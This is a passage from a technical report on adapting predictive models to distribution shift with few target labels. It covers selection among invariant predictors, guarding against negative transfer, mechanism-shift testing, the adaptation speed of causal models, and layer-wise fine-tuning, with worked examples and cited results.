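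A hospital has to deal with one particular target, where the safest predictor may be a poor choice. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome that depends on ten causes and a hidden factor. A model that uses the causes and a marker of the hidden factor is wrong in 1% and 4% of cases in two sources, but in 49% in the target, where the marker has become unreliable. A model that uses only the causes has an error of 20% everywhere. The best stable predictor in this example uses none of the causes. It copies one effect of the outcome, whose mechanism has not changed, and has an error of 3% to 5% everywhere.

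### From causal knowledge to a list of candidates

Kostin and colleagues study how well target labels can choose among such predictors. Their main example is a simplified model of skin cancer, with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
- X₃ = Y + U₃
- X₄ = Y + U₄

In the source, the causes and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, the mechanisms of X₁, X₂ and X₃ each add a constant t. The mechanisms of Y and X₄ stay the same.

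If there are no hidden common causes, someone who knows the graph and the shift set can find the largest invariant subset directly. They remove each effect of the outcome whose mechanism has changed, together with everything it affects. Here only X₃ has to go. The changes in X₁ and X₂ do no harm because the outcome still depends on them in the same way. With less knowledge, the list has to cover every possibility that remains:

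| What is known | Candidate subsets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The graph and the shift set | X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1 |
| The graph, and that Y's mechanism is unchanged | X₁ and X₂, with or without each symptom | 4 |
| Only that invariance held between two sources that differed in X₁ | Every subset that includes X₁ | 8 |
| Nothing | All subsets | 16 |

Kostin and colleagues always add the full source model, which uses every input, because it may be the best choice when the shift is small.

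The list of candidate subsets can be long even with good causal knowledge. With hidden common causes, d inputs can have 2^(d/4) maximal invariant subsets even if the graph and the shift set are known. The best source-trained model may also use a subset that is not invariant, since a symptom that has changed slightly can still be informative. Even a sparse shift can require a very long list. Kostin and colleagues construct a system in which only one known mechanism changes, but a list needs at least 2^(d−1) + 1 candidates to be sure of including the best subset for every possible change to that mechanism. With ten inputs, that is 513 of the 1,024 subsets.

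### The best candidate depends on the size of the shift

In the skin cancer example, the source data lead to these predictions:

- Causes only: X₁ + X₂
- Causes and the unshifted symptom: (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/3 · 3/2, or simply (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2
- Full source model: (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/4 · 4/3, or simply (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3

The last two are averages of their inputs, scaled up by 3/2 and 4/3 to give the lowest error in the source.

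In the target, the higher causes raise the outcome by 2t on average. X₃ rises by 3t and X₄ by 2t, so the full model's prediction rises by 7t/3, which is t/3 too much. This adds t²/9 to its risk:

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and unshifted symptom | Full source model: 1/3 + t²/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1.22 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
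| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.11 |

When the shift is below about 1.22, the full source model is the best of the three, and a hospital that dropped X₃ on causal grounds would make its predictions worse. Above 1.22, dropping X₃ helps, and the benefit grows with the square of the shift. Invariant causal prediction does badly in this example. From the two sources that differ in X₁, it correctly identifies X₁ as a cause but finds no other causes. A model that uses only X₁ has a risk of 2 + t² because it misses the change in X₂.

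Updating the full model's intercept would be simpler and work better here than any of these candidates. The model's only fault in the target is that its predictions are t/3 too high on average, which the update can remove. With n labels, the expected risk is then 1/3 + 1/(3n), whatever the size of the shift. Four labels give a risk of 0.42, compared with 0.5 for the best invariant predictor. Kostin and colleagues leave out this option because their models have no intercept. Their general theory also covers shifts that vary randomly from case to case. A new intercept cannot cancel those shifts, so the case for invariant inputs is stronger there.

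### How the labels choose

The procedure of Kostin and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a source model for each subset on the list, and divide the target labels into two halves.
2. Fit a regression to the first half. Discard every source model whose predictions differ from the regression's by more than the regression's likely error, which is a mean squared difference of the order of d/n. If no source model is left, return the regression.
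3. Use the second half to combine the K remaining models into an aggregate, a weighted average that favours models with low errors.
4. Discard every model whose predictions differ from the aggregate's by more than the order of log K/n.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no more models drop out, and return the aggregate. If step 4 would discard all of them, return the one closest to the aggregate.

One way to choose the weights in step 3 is to make them proportional to exp(−n·R̂/β), where R̂ is a model's average squared error on the n labels and β controls how sharply the weights respond to that error. If two models have errors of 0.5 and 0.8 on 20 labels and β is 2, their weights are in the ratio e⁻⁵ to e⁻⁸, or about 95% and 5%.

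Kostin and colleagues ran the procedure 3,000 times on the skin cancer example with four labels and with eight. When the shift was small, it mostly relied on the full source model. When the shift was large, its median risk approached 0.5 even if the list contained all 16 subsets. For shifts in between, four labels were often too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and the risk rose above 0.5, with longer lists raising it further. Eight labels reduced this problem considerably.

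### How many labels the choice takes

With unlimited source data, Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the excess risk of the result is at most

min{C·d/n, ε + Δ_max}

Here C is a constant, ε is the excess risk of the best candidate, and Δ_max is the largest gap in risk between the best candidate and any other that the procedure cannot reliably rule out. The procedure can reliably rule out candidates whose gap is larger than the order of ε + log K/n. With N source cases, the bound also includes an error of up to the order of √(d/N).

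When two candidates' risks differ by Δ and the better one is nearly optimal, matching the better one takes on the order of 1/Δ labels, and no method can improve on this order. To prove this limit, Kostin and colleagues use a population with two equally common types of case. In one version of the target, the outcome averages √Δ for type 1 and 0 for type 2, and in the other version the averages are swapped. The source data are identical in both versions. In each version, one candidate is exactly right and the other has an excess risk of Δ. With fewer than about 0.1/Δ labels, every algorithm has at least a 3/8 probability of an excess risk of Δ/8 or more in one of the versions.

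Choosing reliably takes many more labels than this minimum. If the noise has variance 1, comparing the two types' average outcomes identifies the right version with probability Φ(√(nΔ)/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For a gap of 0.01, 100 labels identify the right version about 69% of the time and reaching 95% takes about 1,080, but the wrong version is only 0.01 worse.

The guarantee also requires a minimum number of labels, however large the gaps are. Kostin and colleagues give a minimum of the order of d·log(d/α), where α is the permitted chance of failure. With α at 0.05 and ignoring constants, this is 29 labels for six inputs, 760 for 100, and 18 for the four inputs of the skin cancer example, which is more than the simulations used. A lemma in the proof requires even more labels, of the order of d³ or above, although this may only reflect a loose bound. But the minimum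 does not depend on the accuracy required. With 100 inputs and noise of variance 1, a regression on target labels alone needs about 10,000 labels to reach an excess risk of 0.01. Choosing from the candidate list could achieve this with far fewer, but only if the list contains a model that good. The minimum still grows with the size of the model, unlike the r/n rates for low-dimensional changes.

For linear systems with additive shifts, Kostin and colleagues prove that the risk of a candidate that is not invariant almost always grows as t², where t is the size of the shift, while the risk of an invariant one stays constant. Large shifts therefore make the bad candidates easy to detect, and the number of labels needed to detect them falls as 1/t² until it reaches the minimum. Causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. When the shift is small, the full source model may be better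 than the invariant ones, and the differences in risk may be too small to detect.

Even a large shift does not show which invariant predictor is best. In the skin cancer example, the gap between using the causes alone and adding X₄ is 0.5 for every t. For large shifts, the general guarantee is therefore only the risk of the worst invariant predictor on the list.

### Why plain cross-validation can be slower

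MASFT keeps the candidate with the lowest held-out error. With K candidates and n labels, this method in general has an error term of √((log K)/n). Aggregating the candidates instead reduces the term to (log K)/n. For eight candidates and 100 labels, this lowers it from 0.14 to 0.02, before constants.

The difference comes from candidates that make different errors. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and two models with unrelated errors have excess risks of 0.20 and 0.25. Their predictions differ widely, so the difference between their losses varies a lot from case to case, and identifying the better model with 95% probability takes about 1,950 labels. Aggregation can skip this step. A simple average of the two models has an excess risk of only 0.11, because their unrelated errors partly cancel.

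If one model is instead exactly right and the other has an excess risk of 0.05, their predictions are close together, so the comparison is less noisy and about 220 labels are enough. The number grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ². Kostin and colleagues' result for two candidates addresses this case, since it requires the better one to be nearly optimal. Plain selection would need a similar order of labels here, so their procedure's advantage is smaller than the two general rates suggest.

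### Guarding against negative transfer

All the candidates may be bad, for example because the outcome's own mechanism has changed. Choosing the best of them would then be worse than ignoring the source. Step 2 of the procedure prevents this by comparing each candidate with a regression on target labels. It adapts an idea from Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, who show how simpler safeguards fail:

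- **Pooling** fits one model to all the data. If an outcome always occurs in the target and never in the source, and there are more source cases, the pooled model is wrong for every target case.
- **Fine-tuning** among models that fit the source well fails in the same example, because it has already excluded the right model.
- **Validation** chooses between a source model and a target model on held-out labels. Suppose 55% of patients have the outcome in both environments, and the source model correctly predicts "yes" for everyone. With 25 labels for training and 25 for validation, there is still about a 9% chance that most labels in both sets are "no", in which case the hospital replaces a correct model with a wrong one.
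- **Robust validation** keeps the source model unless the target model is better by more than chance would explain. This avoids serious negative transfer, but it cannot combine the two datasets. If two models fit the source equally well and only one of them suits the target, the method may pick the wrong one, reject it, and fall back on a noisy target model.

Hanneke and Kpotufe instead find every model consistent with the target labels and every model consistent with the source data, then return a model that is in both sets. If the sets do not overlap, they take a set of models that the target labels support and choose the one that best fits the source data. Up to constants, the result is never worse than the rate achieved with target labels alone.

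For ordinary linear regression, they also prove that no method can improve in the worst case on the better of the two datasets by more than a constant factor. The excess risk is at least of the order of

min{σ²d/n, λσ²d/N + ε₀}

where λ measures how much the inputs differ and ε₀ is the excess risk in the target of the best source model. A reliable list of candidates can beat this limit because it adds information that is in neither dataset.

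Having more sources makes the choice harder. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Chakraborty and Maity, 2026) compares a method that does not know how biased each source is with an ideal one that does. With one source, not knowing the bias adds almost no error. With any fixed number of sources above one, it can multiply the mean squared error of the estimated parameters by N/(dn), where N is the number of cases in each source, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of target labels. With 3,000 cases per source, six parameters and 50 target labels, this factor is 10, ignoring constants.

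The reason is similar to the one behind the 1/Δ limit. If two sources disagree, only the target labels can show which is right, and they cannot resolve squared differences much smaller than 1/n. The factor is large mainly because the ideal method's error, about d/N, is small. An error of 1/n is still only 1/d of the target-only rate. Chakraborty and Maity show that the factor can be smaller, for example if the hospital can rank its sources from most to least similar.

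### Experiments with sensors, images and genes

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on three real datasets and reported the errors as curves instead of tables. The first dataset came from the light tunnel described earlier. The models predicted one sensor's reading from other measurements, using three source environments with 10,000 cases each. The candidates were all the subsets that passed the invariance test in these sources. In the target environment, a new intervention strongly changed the data. Averaged over 50 runs, the source model had the highest mean absolute error, followed by anchor regression, which is designed to withstand shifts of limited size, and then the intersection returned by invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labels, and it did better than plain selection with larger samples.

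The second experiment predicted the brightness of the tunnel's light from photographs. The candidates were 21 linear models built on CLIP, a pretrained image network that turns each photograph into 512 numbers. Three training methods were each applied to every combination of three source environments. Two of the methods were designed to cope with shifts, but when trained on all three sources they produced models very similar to ordinary regression, and all had high errors in the target. As the number of target labels grew, only the new procedure moved successfully from the best candidate towards a model trained on those labels. Plain selection showed negative transfer. These results are averages over only five runs.

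The third dataset recorded the activity of ten genes in human cells, and the models predicted one gene from the other nine. The sources were untreated cells and three environments in which researchers had suppressed a gene. No subset passed the invariance test, probably because many unmeasured genes affect the ones in the model. The procedure therefore had to start from all 512 subsets, with between 5 and 60 target labels. A list this long helps little by itself, because log 512 is 6.2 and log K/n is therefore not much smaller than the d/n of a regression on nine inputs. Any large gain has to come from discarding most of the candidates in step 2.

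These experiments support the method more than the theorem. The theorem requires cut-offs above certain constants, but Kostin and colleagues set the cut-offs from the estimated noise because this worked best in practice. They also combined the models with exponential weights, which lack the high-probability guarantee that the proof uses. For the gene data, they chose the target environment with the largest shift, where the theory predicts the greatest benefit.

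### When no subset is stable

A list of input subsets can also miss a simple correction. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which three inputs and the outcome are digits from 0 to 9. The outcome is X₁ − X₂ in the source and X₃ − X₂ in the target, both modulo 10, with noise that leaves the result unchanged 91% of the time. No subset of the inputs keeps the same relation to the outcome, but the target uses the same noisy subtraction as the source, with X₃ in place of X₁.

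A learner can train a subtraction module on the source data and use target labels to choose its inputs from six possible ordered pairs. If the digits are independent and uniformly distributed, the module predicts 91% of outcomes correctly with the right pair and at most about 20% with any other, so even five labels would usually be enough to identify the right one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend this to chains of several modules. Their general guarantee for choosing among such chains has the slower 1/√n rate, and the number of labels it requires grows roughly as the cube of the chain's length.

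## Can the changed mechanism be found and replaced on its own?

If only one mechanism has changed, a hospital could find it, relearn it from the target labels and keep the rest of the model. With a few dozen labels, finding the mechanism is often harder than relearning it.

### Testing one mechanism at a time

A mechanism test compares the distribution of a variable, given its direct causes, in the source and in the target. In the earlier example with age, a disease, the concentration of a blood marker and the analyser's reading, each test needs different data from hospital B:

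| Mechanism | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Age | Ages |
| Disease, given age | Ages and outcomes |
| Concentration, given age and disease | Ages, outcomes and true concentrations |
| Reading, given concentration | Readings and true concentrations |

Only the second and third tests use target labels. To test the analyser, the hospital could run ten stored blood samples through its own machine and hospital A's. If each machine repeats its own readings to within about 5%, the average ratio between the two machines' readings has a standard error of about 2%, so a 20% difference would be obvious.

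If nobody has measured the true concentrations, the hospital can only compare readings for patients of the same age and disease status. A difference would show that something between the disease and the printed reading has changed, but that could be either the patients' biology or the machine.

The Mechanism Shift Score, introduced in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, adds up the results of such tests. For a causal graph G it is

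MSS(G) = Σⱼ Σ_{e<e′} 1[Pᵉ(Xⱼ | PAⱼ) ≠ Pᵉ′(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)]

where PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ in G, and e and e′ are two environments. Each term is 1 if the mechanism differs between the two environments and 0 otherwise. The method uses the total to choose between graphs, as described earlier. If the graph is already known, the individual terms show which mechanisms have changed.

The paper compares several tests on simulated systems of six variables, with three environments of 500 cases each and two changed mechanisms per environment. A kernel test, which can detect nonlinear relationships, worked well. A test based on linear correlation was noticeably worse, probably because the simulated mechanisms were nonlinear. For cases where the tests have little power, the paper proposes adding up 1 − p across the tests, where p is each test's p-value, instead of counting only the significant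 results.

### How large a change can 50 labels reveal?

Suppose the outcome is numerical, the noise in its mechanism has standard deviation σ, and the shift adds a constant to the outcome. If the source sample is very large, the estimated change has a standard error of σ/√n with n labels. A two-sided test at the 5% level then has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which is 0.40σ with 50 labels.

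Testing ten unchanged mechanisms at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each change has to be larger before the test detects it:

| Mechanisms tested | Change detected 80% of the time, n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 | Chance of detecting a change of 0.4σ, n = 50 |
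|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40σ | 0.20σ | 0.09σ | 81% |
| 10 | 0.52σ | 0.26σ | 0.12σ | 51% |
| 100 | 0.61σ | 0.31σ | 0.14σ | 26% |

With 50 labels for a yes-or-no outcome, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 20% to about 36% if it tests one mechanism. If it tests ten, the risk must rise to about 42% for the same chance of detection.

As with the intercept update, a change too small to detect is still worth correcting if it exceeds one standard error, which is 0.14σ here. A hospital that corrects only the changes it can detect will therefore miss many useful corrections.

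Assuming that the shift is sparse makes the change easier to locate. If the hospital knows that exactly one of ten mechanisms has changed, it can pick the one with the largest test statistic. For a change of 0.4σ and independent tests, this finds the right mechanism about 81% of the time, compared with 51% for the corrected test.

But the test results are poor evidence for the assumption. Suppose all ten mechanisms have changed by 0.2σ. With 50 labels, the corrected tests would detect one change or none about 80% of the time, so a dense shift would usually look like a sparse one or like no shift.

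### Attributing a fall in performance

A mechanism can change without raising the model's loss much. To find out which changes matter, a hospital can divide the rise in loss among the mechanisms using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The calculation starts from the source distribution, switches the mechanisms to their target versions one at a time, and records how much each switch raises the loss. These amounts depend on the order of the switches, so each mechanism's share is its average over all orders.

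Suppose a model correctly gives young patients a risk of 10% and old patients a risk of 30% in hospital A, where 30% of patients are old. In hospital B, 60% are old and their risk is 50%. The average squared loss in each combination is:

| | Old patients' risk as in A | Old patients' risk as in B |
|---|---|---|
| Ages as in A | 0.126 | 0.150 |
| Ages as in B | 0.162 | 0.210 |

Switching the ages adds 0.036 if it comes first and 0.060 if it comes second, so the share for age is the average, 0.048. The share for the outcome's mechanism is the average of 0.024 and 0.048, which is 0.036. The two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.084.

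Age has the larger share, but correcting for it would not improve any prediction. The loss rises with age only because outcomes are harder to predict for old patients. The excess loss comes entirely from the changed risk and equals 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.024, which is smaller than either share. To decide what to repair, a hospital should therefore attribute the excess loss, which requires both the model's errors and an estimate of the correct predictions.

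The calculation also requires the causal graph and an estimate of each changed mechanism. With 50 labels, about 30 of them from old patients, the outcome mechanism's share of 0.036 has a standard error of about 0.016. Ten mechanisms give 1,024 combinations of old and new versions to evaluate.

### Do causal models adapt faster?

Once the changed mechanism has been found, the target labels are needed only to learn its replacement. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues argued in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) that a model with the right causal structure has this advantage even when the changed mechanism has not been identified. Its unchanged parts already fit the new data, so the expected gradient for their parameters is zero.

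In the paper's example, a cause A and an effect B each have N possible values. If only P(A) changes, a model that factors the joint distribution as P(A) · P(B | A) has to relearn N − 1 parameters, while a model that factors it as P(B) · P(A | B) has to relearn all N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 parameters compared with 99.

Bengio and colleagues simulated this case with 100 training distributions and 100 changed versions of each. Both models first learned the training distribution and then took one gradient step for each new example. The causal model adapted faster. The gap was largest over the first 10 to 20 examples and disappeared with enough data. The researchers proposed using this difference in speed to find out which variable is the cause.

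Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found the argument incomplete, because bounds on the speed of gradient descent typically do not depend on the number of parameters to update. For a suitable step size, the main difference between the two models is how far their parameters have to move, measured by the squared distance

δ = ‖θ_start − θ_best‖²

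If the cause's distribution changes, the anticausal model's δ is at least K times the causal model's, where K is the number of values each variable can take. If the effect's mechanism changes, either model can be closer to its new optimum.

The anticausal model can have a shorter distance to move than the causal model, even when more of its parameters change. Suppose the cause is "yes" half the time and the effect matches it 90% of the time. An intervention then makes the effect "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the cause. In log-odds, the causal model only has to move P(effect = yes | cause = no) from −2.2 to 2.2, a squared distance of 19.3. The anticausal model has to change three parameters, but each moves by only 2.2, for a total squared distance of 14.5.

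Le Priol and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of distributions with K = 20. Under the sampling scheme Bengio and colleagues used, the causal model was clearly faster after changes to the cause, and the anticausal model was faster after changes to the effect. Under a second scheme, which treats the two variables symmetrically, the causal model was only slightly faster after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. With ten-dimensional Gaussian variables, the causal model was slightly faster after changes to the cause, and the two models were equally fast after changes to the effect.

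*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extends the analysis to systems with a sensitive attribute, such as sex. In the cases studied, the causal model started at least as close to its new optimum as the anticausal model did to its own. The two distances were equal when only the distribution of the sensitive attribute changed.

These studies measure how fast a model learns the whole joint distribution, which a hospital may not need. If only the distribution of the cause changes, a model that predicts the effect from the cause needs no correction. The model does need correction if the mechanism that produces the effect changes, but in that case causal structure does not guarantee faster learning.

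### Modular networks with 10 or 20 variables

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared modular and monolithic models on larger simulated systems. All the models had the same architecture, with a separate small network for each variable. They differed in which inputs those networks could use and in how they were trained. The two monolithic models predicted each variable from all the others, and one of them was trained specifically to adapt quickly. The modular models predicted each variable from its direct causes, its direct effects, both, or a set of causes learned from data. Each shift replaced one variable's mechanism with random values.

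After training on 1,000 cases, the structured models adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones. The causal versions were slightly faster than the other structured models. With few adaptation samples, the monolithic models overfitted even after a single gradient step, and they changed many modules whose mechanisms had stayed the same. The causal models mainly updated the right module, even when the researchers allowed every module to change.

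Before adaptation, the version that used both causes and effects had the lowest loss on average, but it failed badly when predicting the direct causes of the changed variable because it still used that variable as evidence about them.

Scherrer and colleagues also tested a compromise between updating one module and updating all of them. Each module's learning rate depended on its loss on the new data, with the highest rate for the module that fit worst. This sped up adaptation when samples were scarce. However, it could give a high learning rate to a module whose mechanism hasn't changed, because a variable that was always hard to predict has a high loss anyway. Comparing each module's loss on the new data with its loss on the source data would avoid this.

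The results show what is possible under favourable conditions. The researchers generated the data from causal graphs without feedback, gave the models all the causal variables, and changed one mechanism at a time.

### Relearning a mechanism without target labels

Measured effects of the outcome can sometimes replace the labels. In *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models*, Javidian (2026) assumes a known causal graph in which only the outcome's mechanism has changed. The algorithm estimates the missing outcomes from all the other variables, adjusts only the outcome's mechanism to fit these estimates, and repeats.

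In an example with seven variables, this reduced the root mean squared error from 6.46 for the source model to 1.12. But dropping the changed mechanism would have been simpler and more accurate than relearning it. In the example's equations, the outcome T has two observed effects, T plus noise and 2T plus noise, and both noise terms have variance 1. The estimate (first effect + 2 × second effect)/5 therefore has a root mean squared error of √(1/5), or about 0.45, whatever the mechanism of T. Relearning is more useful when the effects are noisier and less informative about the outcome.

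### Keeping the equations and changing the noise

In *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) assume instead that the functions in the structural equations are the same everywhere but that the distribution of every noise term may change. In this report's terminology, noise is part of a mechanism, so this can be a dense shift.

Their method has three steps:

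1. Use several source environments to learn an invertible function that converts each case into independent noise values.
2. Convert the labelled target cases into noise values and recombine these values in every possible way.
3. Convert the combinations back into cases and train a predictor on them.

Under the equations X = S₁ and Y = X + S₂, the labelled cases (1, 3) and (4, 5) have noise values (1, 2) and (4, 1). Recombining these values gives (1, 1) and (4, 2), which correspond to the new cases (1, 2) and (4, 6). With six labelled cases and four variables, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. They use the assumption that the noise terms are independent, but contain no new measurements.

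Teshima and colleagues tested this on petrol consumption in 18 countries, with 19 yearly observations for each. Each country was the target in turn, with six labelled years for training and 13 for testing, and results were averaged over ten random splits. The method had a lower average error than a regression on the six labels alone in 12 countries, and in ten it had the lowest error of all the methods tested. Its error was about a third of that regression's for the United States but 43% higher for Ireland, perhaps because the equations there are different. Training on the other countries' data directly, or pooling them with the six labels, led to negative transfer in 12 of the 18 countries.

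The margins were sometimes tiny, as in Denmark, where the errors were 3.23 and 3.26 on the paper's scale. The experiment also treated consecutive years as independent. For hospitals, the main limitation is the assumption that the functions do not change. A new analyser breaks this assumption, and Teshima and colleagues note that different treatment policies would too.

### Reusing source modules in a new arrangement

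In the subtraction example from the previous section, the target used the same operation as the source but took one of its inputs from a different variable. That example assumed that the source's inputs were known. When they are not, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim list up to 98 candidate predictors. Each uses an ordered set of target inputs and is trained either on target labels alone or on those labels pooled with source data, whose inputs may be in any order. They then use held-out target labels to choose among the candidates.

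The source data help because the operation takes a lot of data to learn. Two digits have 100 possible combinations, each with ten possible results, so the table has 1,000 probabilities. Fifty target labels are too few to estimate these, but they can show which inputs to connect to a table learned from the source data.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend this to circuits, in which the output of one module is an input to the next. If the learner knows the graphs and which modules match, the excess risk is of the order of

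a·v^(c+1)/N + b·v^(c+1)/n

Here a is the number of steps that match a source module, b is the number that do not, v is the number of values each variable can take, and c is the largest number of inputs to any step. The formula leaves out factors that depend on the probability of the rarest combination of values. With v = 10 and c = 2, a single unmatched step adds a term of 1,000/n, so one missing module is enough to make adaptation slow even if all the others are available.

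If the learner has to search for the arrangement, the bound gains the slower term mentioned earlier, of order √(T³ log T / n), where T is the total number of variables in the target circuit. Ignoring constants, the border between fast and slow adaptation is therefore at about ∛n variables, or about 4 for 50 labels and 10 for 1,000.

The size of the circuit depends on which modules the source provides. The construction needs about 3v steps to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers using only maximum, minimum and subtraction. If the source also has a module for the remainder after division, 3·log₂ v steps are enough. With v = 1,000, that is about 30 steps instead of 3,000.

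In simulations with ten-valued variables and five inputs, the search needed about 5 target examples to match a method given the true structure when the data included intermediate steps, and about 15 when it did not. When the last step was a multiplication that no source module performed, the search did as well as learning from the target alone. Pooling the source and target data was much worse, with a log loss 1 to 2 higher.

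Another experiment used Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor as the target. The search matched the informed method after about 20 examples, while a model trained only on target data still had a log loss 0.13 higher after 1,000. These results are far better than the bound implies. For a circuit of ten variables and five examples, the search term is above 20, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

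The symbolic search becomes impractical for long circuits because the number of arrangements grows quickly. A version trained by gradient descent avoids the search, but its log loss was 0.1 to 0.3 higher than the informed method's when the source contained the right modules. The theory also assumes no hidden common causes.

### Tuning one part of a neural network

An ordinary image network has no module for each causal variable, but its layers process the image in sequence, so a change near the input may need a repair in the early layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) by retraining one block of layers on labelled target data and freezing the rest.

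"Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" proves that, for a simple network v·φ(Bx), where φ sets negative values to zero, the right layer to change depends on the shift. If an invertible matrix A distorts every input, replacing the first-layer weights B with BA⁻¹ undoes the distortion, while changing only v may not be enough. For example, if a new camera halves the brightness of every pixel, doubling the weights in B restores the original predictions. If the outcome is instead multiplied by a constant, rescaling v corrects the predictions, but changing only B may not. For instance, if the constant is negative and all the weights in v are positive, no choice of B can produce the negative outputs needed.

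The experiments compared accuracy in the target after different kinds of tuning. The fourth column shows accuracy after tuning only the best single block, chosen using held-out target labels. The fifth shows accuracy for an automatic method that gives a higher learning rate to weights whose gradients are large relative to their size.

| Shift | No tuning | All layers | Best block | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
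| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-C) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Corrupted larger photographs (ImageNet-C) | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| New subtypes of living things (Living-17) | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| New subtypes of 30 categories (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Reversed labels (CIFAR-Flip) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
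| Hair colour no longer linked to gender (CelebA) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes, and the last layer for the other three shifts. The gains over tuning all the layers were mostly between 0.4 and 4 percentage points. The largest gain was for reversed labels, a shift that someone who knows about it can correct without retraining by swapping the names of the outputs.

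On corrupted images, tuning only the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over tuning all layers shrank as the number of labels increased. This fits Lee and colleagues' explanation that full tuning overfits a small sample and loses useful knowledge from the source data.

The same pattern appeared in two datasets with natural shifts. On tissue images from a new hospital, tuning only the network's first layer reached 95.6% accuracy, against 92.3% for tuning all layers and 90.1% for tuning only the last. The hospitals' images differed in lighting, which is a change near the input. On satellite images from other regions and years, tuning the last three layers worked best, at 44.9%, against 38.9% for all layers and 36.9% for the last layer alone.

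Retraining only the last layer is a common choice when a model relies on a misleading clue, such as water in the background of a bird photograph. The earlier layers may already detect both the bird and the water, so retraining only has to change how much weight each receives. Lee and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that this works for such clues. However, retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the frozen layers have lost. *Adapt, But Don't Forget* (2025) found this limitation in road-lane detection, where a retrained output module still had to use features learned from the source roads.

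### How reliably can the right layers be chosen?

To check whether the location of a fault matters, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block at a time and then retrained one block, or all of them:

| Retrained part | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
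| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the wrong block could fail badly, while retraining everything lost at most 5 percentage points. In the last column, retraining the third block fully compensated for damage to the last layer, so a successful repair does not prove where the fault was. The retraining used the CIFAR-10 test set, which has far more than a few dozen labels.

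The automatic method gave the highest weights to the damaged block. On real shifts, it matched or beat full tuning in all seven tasks but usually did worse than tuning only the best block. Finding that block by cross-validation requires one round of training per block and held-out target labels.

*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) later tested the choice of layers more strictly by trying all 35 ways of choosing three of seven layer groups to repair an image classifier with 453 errors on 10,000 test images. All the results were within about 0.2 percentage points of the original accuracy, and an earlier claim that its diagnostic method selected especially good layers did not hold up. The experiment seems to have used ordinary errors, not a distribution shift, where the right choice may matter more. It still shows why a selected set of layers should be compared with the alternatives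 as well as with the unrepaired model.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) reports a larger benefit for a language model. The method selects layers without using correct answers and trains small additions to their weights. It reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for randomly chosen layers. However, training used 5,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about what happens with 50.

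Another option is to make a small change in every layer instead of choosing which layers to change. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) retrains only the numbers that rescale and shift the signals inside an image network. A standard network of this kind, with 768 channels, has about 38,000 of these numbers, which is a tiny fraction of its weights but still hundreds of times more than a few dozen labels.

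### A detector that was too unreliable to use

*Compositional Shift Algebra* (Hang and Cai, 2026) reports a failed attempt to find and repair the changed module in a simulated robot. The robot had separate modules for interpreting camera images, choosing actions and predicting their results. A learned detector was supposed to infer which modules had changed and activate corrections only for those.

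In a block-stacking task, the detector's accuracy for the dynamics module, which predicts the results of actions, was only 0.71. Hang and Cai judged this too low for the method to be usable. A better detector might not have been enough, because even a version given the correct list of changed modules did not beat strong methods that always updated the same modules.

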